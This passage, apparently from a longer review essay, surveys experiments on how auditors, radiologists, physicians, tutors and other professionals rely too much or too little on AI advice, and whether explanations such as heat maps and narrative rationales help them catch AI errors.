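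The results are fragile. In the bank study, the difference between the two conditions is significant only because the researchers excluded 29 auditors who misidentified the source of the evidence or the bank's method. In the insurance study, extra detail seemed to raise reliance on the AI and lower reliance on the human specialist, but either change by itself could be due to chance.

Commerford and Holman argue that auditors rely on the label when they have little else to judge by. This would explain label effects when the output is opaque, but not why the Greek teachers responded to the label, although they had everything they needed to work out the fair mark.

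Auditors may also rate a human specialist lower for using AI. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which experienced auditors reviewed a company's aggressive assumption about a discount rate, which affects an asset's apparent value. A specialist always raised the same objection to the assumption, but relied on AI either heavily or lightly. Before the review, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skills, which often included digital ones, and others wrote about their strongest.

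Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent. As a result, they more readily accepted the company's aggressive figure. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice in this way. The second experiment added a control group who wrote about their commute, according to *Study*, a University of Illinois article on the research (Moone, 2026). Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

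Peecher and colleagues conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms can be self-protection. An auditor might also have a sensible reason to discount a specialist who relies on AI, such as suspecting that the specialist did less checking. But that reason would apply equally whichever skills the auditor had just written about, so it can't easily explain why the writing task made a difference.

Financial executives, whose work auditors check, have shown the opposite preference. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes an experiment by Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie in which 115 executives valued a patent for a fictitious company after seeing an auditor's estimate. When the executives read that the company used AI for valuations, they moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if it came from an AI than if from a person, a difference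 of about $1 million. When the company used human specialists, the executives rated the two sources as about equally reasonable.

The article concludes that managers at companies already using AI trust it more. But the researchers assigned the company's use of AI in the scenario, so the result need not reflect experience with the technology. Executives may have found it hard to reject an AI's estimate on behalf of a company that relied on AI for its own estimates.

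### What could reconcile the results

Teachers shown a harsh mark and executives at a company that used AI both deferred more when advice was labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. Some auditors deferred less. The civil servants in the first section, who predicted teachers' performance, also followed an algorithm less than they followed a human expert. The label made no detectable difference to physicians.

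The direction of the error can't explain this pattern by itself. The specialists in the auditing experiments were strict too, since they argued for lower profits or less generous assumptions. If people generally took a machine's strictness for competence, auditors should have given the AI more weight. The difference was that a teacher could accept the harsh mark by leaving it alone, whereas an auditor who accepted the AI's evidence had to challenge a client. Professionals may think an AI's judgment is enough to justify doing nothing but not enough to justify confronting someone, though none of these experiments tested that explanation.

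The type of task probably matters too. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on an algorithm less than it increased reliance on a human adviser, and that this difference was greater for financial reporting decisions than for operating decisions. In the Greek experiment, the estimated effect was larger among humanities teachers than among science and mathematics teachers, although one might expect people to defer to machines mainly on objective tasks.

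The experiments also differ in what they told participants about the sources. Gaube's physicians read that both sources performed as well as experts, and the auditing studies also presented both as credible. The Greek teachers saw only "colleague" or "algorithmic grading system" and had to make their own assumptions about accuracy. Reliance can also depend on the kind of AI described. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) reports experiments by Ulla and Commerford in which auditors and business graduates relied more on an algorithm that learns from new data than on a fixed one, particularly when the estimate was uncertain.

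A threat to professional skill could explain why auditors resisted AI while executives, who only received the audit, did not. It would also fit the larger label effect among teachers confident with technology, if that difference is real. It only partly fits Gaube's radiologists, who thought less of the AI's advice than the other physicians did, as people defending their expertise might, but followed it as readily as a colleague's.

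## Studies in which professionals rely too little on AI

Some auditors in the label experiments gave an AI's evidence less weight than a human specialist's, and researchers have also found algorithm aversion among loan officers. Discounting advice is a mistake only if the advice deserved more weight. To find out, researchers need to know how well the AI performs alone and how well people perform without it.

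### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made both comparisons with 227 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients in Stanford University's hospital system. For each X-ray, they estimated the probability of various abnormalities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

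The radiologists worked under four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Most read different patients' X-rays in each condition, but 68 read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 program that uses only the image. Beforehand, the radiologists read a summary of its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output.

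Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists judged every case, and the researchers used their average opinion as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy, bringing their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' average opinion. However, the specialists had also seen the history, so reading it might have made the radiologists agree with them more often even in cases where the history was misleading.

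The AI's predictions improved radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worsened them when the AI gave a mid-range probability. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and harmed the assessments of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Ordinary inconsistency may explain part of the second result, because someone who gives an extreme estimate will tend to give a less extreme one the next time. It can't explain the first result, because those cases were grouped by the AI's score.

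A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's score would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust does not seem to be why they missed the gain available from the AI.

### How the radiologists combined the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with a Bayesian reader, an ideal person who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. This reader starts with the odds suggested by their own reading of the case. They then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often the AI gives such a score to patients with the abnormality divided by how often it gives it to patients without. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

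log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

For the Bayesian reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the AI's score partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. The likelihood ratio must account for this overlap by comparing patients whose X-rays looked equally suspicious to the radiologist.

In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI a weight of 0.26, and treated the two as independent. Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight on the AI "automation neglect". They use "automation bias" to mean giving the AI too much weight, whether or not the person checked the evidence.

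For example, suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance that this patient does. The AI puts the chance at 30%. Taken alone, that score raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of 3.86. But the radiologist has already seen something suspicious. Suppose that among X-rays that look this suspicious, 15% of patients with the abnormality and 20% of those without it get an AI score of about 30%, because the AI usually scores real cases higher. The correct likelihood ratio is then 0.75, so the score is mild evidence that the patient is healthy.

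The Bayesian reader gets odds of 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5, a probability of 33%. With the radiologists' estimated weights and natural logarithms, the log odds are 0.88 × log 0.67 + 0.26 × log 3.86, which is almost zero, or a probability of 50%. The AI's score should have lowered the radiologist's estimate by 7 points but raised it by 10 instead.

If the AI had given a score of 2% instead, the likelihood ratio would be 0.18 taken alone and, say, 0.25 after allowing for overlap. The Bayesian reader would lower their estimate from 40% to 14%, but the radiologist would lower theirs only to 31%.

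In this model, a reader who only underweights the AI loses some of its benefit but never does worse than without it. The harm comes from treating the AI's evidence as new when it overlaps with what the reader already has. In 22.5% of the readings that the researchers classified, the AI's score favored one conclusion by itself and the opposite conclusion after allowing for this overlap. The AI made radiologists less accurate in those readings.

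Giving the AI a low weight could be a rough but sensible way to allow for the overlap. However, the researchers also estimated two models in which radiologists do allow for it, and the average weight on the AI was still only 0.25 in one and 0.53 in the other. Individual radiologists varied widely, and about 48% did better with the AI.

### Doctors who scored below the language model

The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving American doctors GPT-4. In late 2023, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated lead over the conventional group was 16 points.

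The doctors may have rejected correct answers or never seen them. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and gave the model each complete case with the questions. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and about a quarter of them had used the model at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest that this difference in prompts may explain the gap. The trial therefore shows that the doctors missed a benefit, but it does not show how much of that benefit they lost by rejecting good advice.

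Later trials with newer models were more encouraging. The trained doctors in Pakistan, for example, gained far more from a language model. In the Madrid study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the assistant offered its suggestions automatically, so doctors did not need to write a good prompt. Those who saw the suggestions did about as well as the assistant alone (odds ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44), although the interval is wide enough that they could have done much worse.

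### Tutors who overrode correct judgments

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether messages praising students were effective. Good praise, for example, mentions a student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Participants worked without AI in one round. In other rounds, GPT-4's label appeared on screen, where they could not miss it. The label was right for 16 of every 20 messages.

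The table shows how often people's judgments matched the AI's.

| Group | Matched right AI label, label hidden | Matched right AI label, label shown | Matched wrong AI label, label hidden | Matched wrong AI label, label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 74.9% | 79.4% | 51.6% | 66.0% |
| Non-tutors | 77.7% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 75.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors often overrode correct advice. Tutors who saw the AI's label went against it on about 21% of the messages where it was right, compared with 13% for non-tutors. Without the label, tutors were wrong on 25% of those messages, so correct advice fixed few of their mistakes. Overall, tutors who saw the label were right 70.3% of the time and non-tutors 74.2%. Anyone who accepted every label would have been right 80% of the time.

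This is weak evidence about expertise. The tutors were more willing to overrule the AI, but they were 22 years old on average, and without AI they did no better than the non-tutors (69.6% and 71.4%).

### Weighing gains against losses

Professionals can rely too little or too much on AI even in a study where it helps them a great deal. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear, nose and throat doctors in Seoul diagnosed 100 images taken inside patients' ears. Three months later they diagnosed the same images with an AI's answers on screen. The AI's main diagnosis was right for 95 of the images. Without the AI, junior residents were right 54% of the time, senior residents 65% and professors 79%.

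Across 1,300 assessments, the doctors corrected 384 of their initial errors in the second session and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI's advice probably caused few of those 46 changes. The AI agreed with the doctor's original, correct diagnosis in 33 of them, which Yi and colleagues attribute to doctors' inconsistency from one session to the next. The AI contradicted the correct diagnosis in only the other 13.

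Inconsistency would also have produced some of the 384 corrections, but it's impossible to tell how many without a second unaided session. The researchers excluded healthy ears and any image on which two specialists disagreed, so the ratio of gains to losses could be quite different in an ordinary clinic.

The doctors still missed part of the AI's benefit by relying on it too little. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they rejected the AI's answer 104 times and were wrong in 71 of those cases. Because the AI was wrong on only five images, the study's counts imply that at least 55 of those 71 errors came from rejecting a right answer. By comparison, doctors abandoned 13 right diagnoses when the AI was wrong.

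The professors accepted 66% of the AI diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. With the AI, the professors' accuracy rose to 89.7%, below the senior residents' 93.8%. However, there were only three professors, and accepting more advice will look like the better choice in any test where the AI is right 95% of the time.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, a 2020 study of 12 dermatologists, also found a large gain in accuracy despite frequent overreliance. AI support raised the dermatologists' accuracy at telling melanomas from harmless moles from 65.0% to 73.6%. When a dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time, but such cases made up only about 10% of the total.

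### What the pooled studies show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination performed 0.46 better than the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse when the AI was better.

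The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find new studies of generative AI and extract their results. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, and removing outliers reduces it to 0.20.

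In a task with right and wrong answers, a team's score equals the AI's score, plus the AI errors that people correct, minus the right AI answers that they replace with wrong ones. A team that scores below the AI alone must therefore have made more harmful overrides than helpful ones.

Many of the pooled experiments did not involve professionals checking advice, though, and some measured speed or creativity. The better of two measured scores also tends to include some luck, so it is a slightly unfair benchmark. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall shortfall or gain among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

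Some researchers conclude that human checks on AI will soon do more harm than good. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct it will tend to make its results worse. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and two of the four have financial interests in AI companies.

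The argument for relying more on AI is strongest where the AI is better on every kind of case. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI was better on average, but radiologists did better when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would usually assign a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. For cloudy patches in the lungs, if missing one is harmful enough, that policy would involve a radiologist in about half of the cases.

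### Why the same person makes both errors

People who underrely on AI often overrely on it too, as the nurses and physicians did in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. This can happen without any change in how much they trust the AI. Suppose a reviewer judges how plausible each recommendation seems and accepts those above a threshold. Correct recommendations seem more plausible on average, but some look odd, and some wrong ones look sensible. The reviewer will therefore reject some correct recommendations and accept some wrong ones, unless they accept or reject nearly everything. More trust lowers the threshold, so the reviewer rejects fewer correct recommendations but accepts more wrong ones. To reduce both errors, the reviewer has to get better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, an ability psychologists call discrimination.

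In the tutor experiment, non-tutors trusted the AI more than tutors did, accepting more of its right labels and more of its wrong ones. The two groups were almost equally good at telling right labels from wrong. Signal detection theory's standard measure of this ability, called discrimination, is *d*′, which is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The group averages in the table give a *d*′ of 0.41 for tutors and 0.42 for non-tutors.

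The non-tutors scored higher because most of the labels were right. If each group had kept its own acceptance rates, the tutors would have scored higher with any AI that was right less than about 57% of the time. Seeing the labels also did not help either group tell right answers from wrong ones. When the labels were hidden, both groups' answers matched the right labels more often than the wrong ones, by 23 or 24 percentage points. Showing the labels reduced this difference to 13 points for tutors and 11 for non-tutors, because the wrong labels swayed people more than the right ones did.

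The radiologist in the worked example makes both errors while giving the AI the same weight, 0.26. When the AI's score is 2%, the radiologist adjusts the estimate too little, and when it is 30%, in the wrong direction. Persuading the radiologist to trust the AI fully, with both weights equal to 1 but still no allowance for overlap, would bring the first estimate to 11%, closer to the correct 14%, but would raise the second from 50% to 72%, further from the correct 33%.

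## Experiments on explanations

Many developers and regulators hope that explanations will help reviewers tell right advice from wrong. An explanation could give reviewers a sign that the advice is wrong, such as a reason that does not fit the case, or it could simply make the advice more convincing. Researchers can test which effect occurs by comparing people who see an explanation with people who see only the recommendation. The group that sees the explanation should reject more of the wrong advice if it helps them detect errors, but accept more advice, right or wrong, if it only persuades them.

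### What each kind of explanation can reveal

| Explanation | What the reviewer sees | An error it could expose | An error it could leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The parts of an image that most influenced the output | The program judged the lungs by looking at the bones | The program looked at the right patch of lung and misread it |
| Feature list | The facts that raised or lowered a score | A loan score counts a missed payment that never happened | The facts are right, but the score gives one of them too much weight |
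| Similar examples | Past cases with the same label | The examples plainly show something else | The examples look alike but differ in a way the image doesn't show |
| Narrative explanation | Reasons in ordinary prose | The text mentions a symptom the patient does not have | Every statement is true, but the conclusion is wrong |

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a simulated AI that mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the picture with the similar examples the AI showed could see the mistake.

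Even a useful explanation may expose only some errors. Suppose a chest X-ray program is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of those errors happen because it relied on something outside the lungs. The heat map looks odd in those 20 cases and in 18 of the 900 cases the program gets right. An odd heat map raises the chance of error from 10% to 53%, but a normal one lowers it only to about 8%, because the other 80 errors also have normal heat maps. A reviewer who finds a normal heat map very reassuring will therefore do worse on those 80 errors.

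### Heat maps that showed the mistake

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a clearly wrong heat map. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. The clinicians saw chest X-rays with a model's rating of whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

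The clinicians' unaided accuracy was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers deliberately trained some other models to be biased. One of these rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not prevent the drop.

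The error cue was on the screen, so the clinicians must have overlooked it, misunderstood it or given it too little weight. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. To interpret highlighted collarbones, for example, they have to realise that the colour shows what influenced the model, that bones can reveal a patient's age, and that the model may have used age as a shortcut. A radiologist familiar with such software might have found this easier than the hospital clinicians in the experiment did.

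People also have to look at an explanation to learn anything from it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin for a patient. The physicians chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, next to four kinds of explanation, and could change their doses. Some recommendations were unsafe.

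The physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The average for each explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect the physicians from unsafe advice, but acknowledge that the study was too small to settle this. The physicians may well have consulted the explanations more when the advice looked dangerous, since attention to them rose by about 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen. The physicians rated the explanations as useful (3.2 out of 4 on average), but their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations.

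*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people's attention to explanations depended on how surprising the AI's answer was. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when the reviewer and the AI have made the same mistake, because the answer doesn't surprise the reviewer, who then has little reason to study the explanation that might have exposed the error.

### Written explanations for medical students

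Khanna and colleagues tested narrative explanations on 257 medical students in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs a patient needed. For each question, the students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. About half of the students also saw an explanation. The recommendations were right for about 73% of the questions. Accuracy here means the probability that a student gave to the correct drug, so it can rise even if the student's first choice stays the same.

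The results differ between two versions of the paper. *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, which seems to be the earlier version, reports that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered accuracy by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. In the later version, the gain is 6.3 points (from 87.4% to 93.7%) and the loss is 4.9 points (from 14.3% to 9.4%). Both versions describe the same number of students and decisions, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

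The later version also separates students by whether their first answer was right. Explanations increased overreliance. When students began with the right drug and the AI recommended a wrong one, their final probability for the right drug was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. But explanations also reduced underreliance. When students began with a wrong drug and the AI was right, their final probability for the right drug was 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

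Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to think the AI was to change their mind as much as these students did. Without explanations, this was 83.9% when the AI was right and 75.8% when it was wrong. The AI's true accuracy was 73%, so the students already gave it somewhat too much weight. Explanations raised the figures by 4.3 and 3.4 points, to 88.2% and 79.2%, so they increased the AI's influence by nearly the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

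One of the explanations shows why a student might struggle to find an error. The patient is 68, has had a heart attack and has very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The AI gives a 70% probability to atorvastatin, a statin that mainly lowers cholesterol, and 30% to fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides. The explanation lists the patient's test results and gives the rule that patients at such high risk should get a statin first. A student can check the test results against the case, but the results don't determine which problem to treat first. A student who doesn't know the rule can't tell from the explanation whether the AI has applied it correctly.

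When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy even among students who saw its probabilities. Their accuracy fell by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points among students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues infer that explanations turn expressed uncertainty into false certainty. However, the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Among students who saw explanations, those shown probabilities were still more accurate on the AI's errors (11.6%) than those shown a single recommendation (7.3%).

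### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether explanations help on average depends on how often the AI is right. If *r* is the AI's accuracy, *g* is the gain from explanations when it is right and *h* is the loss when it is wrong, the average effect is *rg* − (1 − *r*)*h*. This is zero when

*r* = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

With the earlier figures, the break-even accuracy is 4.6 / (4.3 + 4.6), or about 52%. With the later ones it is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. GPT-4o was well above both, so explanations helped on average, by 1.9 points on the earlier figures and 3.3 on the later ones. (The earlier version gives the net gain as 3.2 points, which does not follow from its own figures.)

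This calculation assumes that the gain and the loss would stay the same with a less accurate AI, although people might learn to ignore its explanations. It also treats every percentage point as equally important, which a hospital might not want to do if the AI's errors tended to be dangerous. If a point lost on those errors counted three times as much as a point gained elsewhere, the break-even accuracy would be 76% on the earlier figures and 70% on the later ones. Explanations from an AI that is right 73% of the time would then be worth giving based on the figures in the later version of the paper, but not those in the earlier version.

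Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. If the AI is more accurate when it is more confident, most of the explanations people see will support right answers. The researchers estimate that a threshold of 85% would improve accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 points if explanations were always shown.

The comparison seems mistaken. Only 52% of cases were above the threshold, and the 4.4 points appear to be the average gain in those cases alone. Explanations would have no effect in the other 48%, so the gain across all cases would be about 2.3 points, less than the gain from always explaining. The threshold also did little to select cases the AI got right, since the AI was right in 74.4% of cases above it and about 73% of all cases.

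The proposal could still work with an AI whose confidence is informative, but the best threshold would probably be lower than 85%. If every point counts equally, an explanation is worth showing whenever the AI's chance of being right is above the break-even accuracy of 44% to 52%. A threshold of 85% makes sense only if the losses matter much more than the gains.

### Skin disease: lay people and physicians

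*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in the same task. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a narrative explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

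| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Narrative explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

None of the explanations made lay people better at resisting wrong predictions. Compared with the prediction alone, the narrative explanation raised their performance by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Here the AI was right 83% of the time, and narratives produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone.

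The narratives rarely described a sign that was absent. More often, they cited ambiguous signs in support of the AI's answer. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. GPT-4V had to justify another model's prediction, so it selected features that fitted that prediction. Such an explanation is weak evidence that the prediction is right. A dermatologist may know that harmless moles can also be asymmetrical, but most lay people do not.

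In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of many skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time on the four main diseases in the study. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient and suggest that they checked the explanations against their own medical knowledge. Deferring to the AI was more common in a comparison group of 320 medical students.

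However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without the AI's help they diagnosed only one photograph in nine correctly, so they seldom had a correct answer for it to overturn, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another did not change their score. They also made limited use of good advice. The AI was correct about 79% of the time, but even with its help their first diagnosis was correct only about a third of the time. Some of their apparent resilience may therefore have been underreliance. They listed the correct disease among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so they often considered the AI's answer without ranking it first.

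Narrative explanations helped physicians the least. They raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 17.7 points, about 8 points less than the prediction alone did, although this difference could be due to chance. Physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely with narratives than without AI.

### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Some made a diagnosis before seeing it. Others saw it first, answered, and then reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden.

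There is a good argument for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer. They can then treat disagreement with the AI as a reason to look at the case again, even without an explanation. If they see the AI's answer first, it may influence how they read the case, making them more likely to agree whether or not the AI is right, and they lose that cue to possible errors.

The evidence from this experiment is weaker than the argument. Seeing the AI first made no detectable difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians. Xu and colleagues base their concern mainly on the number of "deferential" participants, who gave right answers only when the AI was right. Among lay people, the proportion of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first, but this difference could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase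 was 19 points, for those who saw narrative explanations.

Each of the eight conditions had about 19 of the 153 physicians, so an increase of 19 points is about four physicians. The measure also works badly for a task this hard. Each physician saw only two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would misjudge all of those photographs about three times in four, and could then count as deferential.

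Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests a remedy in which users must propose a diagnosis before the AI points out other possibilities. There is no sign in the experiment that this order would lower accuracy, but it would take longer, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the AI is right.

### More agreement without better decisions

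A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, was a more realistic test. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions to advance or reject 48 real proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a narrative explanation. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an expert panel.

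*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the latest version of the study, AI recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with narrative explanations did not. The narratives made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, so they rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The researchers suggest that evaluators relied on the persuasive text instead of checking independently, and so overrode the AI less often when it was wrong.

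Earlier accounts were more favourable to narratives. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, an article about a 2024 draft, described the narrative approach as particularly effective. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a 2025 conference paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that evaluators in both AI groups outperformed those without AI. These two accounts and the latest version all describe 228 evaluators and 48 proposals, so the changes probably come from how the researchers analysed the data. Both the conference paper and the latest version report that narratives increased compliance without improving performance over the recommendation alone.

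Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article from a technology consultancy, adds that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without narratives, and 54% of the time when they did not. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from the recommendation. Narratives also led evaluators to advance fewer weak proposals, so the narratives partly exchanged one kind of error for another. That exchange could be worthwhile in fraud detection, where a missed problem may cost more than an unnecessary investigation. It is worse in an early search for promising ideas, where a rejected proposal may not be reconsidered.

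Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people recruited online to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

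Narrative explanations did not change average accuracy. Participants followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but the extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, reliance rose at least as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

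In both experiments, reviewers could compare the explanation with the facts in front of them, but those facts did not determine the answer. A student's absences and study hours do not show whether the student passed, and a proposal does not show whether the project will succeed. Even a careful reader would often have found nothing wrong with an explanation for a wrong prediction. Only the 72 experts among the MIT Solve evaluators were checking work in their own profession.

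### Avoiding explanations

People may decline to look at an explanation because of what it could reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Some explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being non-white or female. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit.

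When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants wanted to see the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. This suggests that participants avoided the explanations because they preferred not to know about discrimination they were being paid to go along with, and not just to save time. Chan calls this willful ignorance.

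The explanations here revealed that a prediction was unfair, though not necessarily inaccurate. A loan officer who overrode the AI might lose the lender money and still make the right decision, since American law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex. A bank that pays its staff only for repayment therefore gives them a reason to avoid the information they need to catch unfair predictions.

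In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. They did not think ahead about how an explanation could combine with what they already knew. Suppose a bank manager knows that an applicant's missed payment was the bank's own mistake. The manager cannot tell from a high default score alone whether to worry. If a feature list shows that the score is high because of the missed payment, the manager knows to discount the score. A manager who considers only whether the list is informative by itself will miss this benefit and may accept or reject the score blindly.

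### Explanations that people can check

The case for explanations is strongest when they make claims that the reviewer can check against something other than the AI's own account. If an explanation cites a missed payment, for example, a bank manager can check it against the bank's records. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians could check the citations given by CORA, an AI system. When they judged that no cited source supported CORA's answer, they rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one from CORA. In a field study, disclosing the AI's rationales also helped loan evaluators find contradictions.

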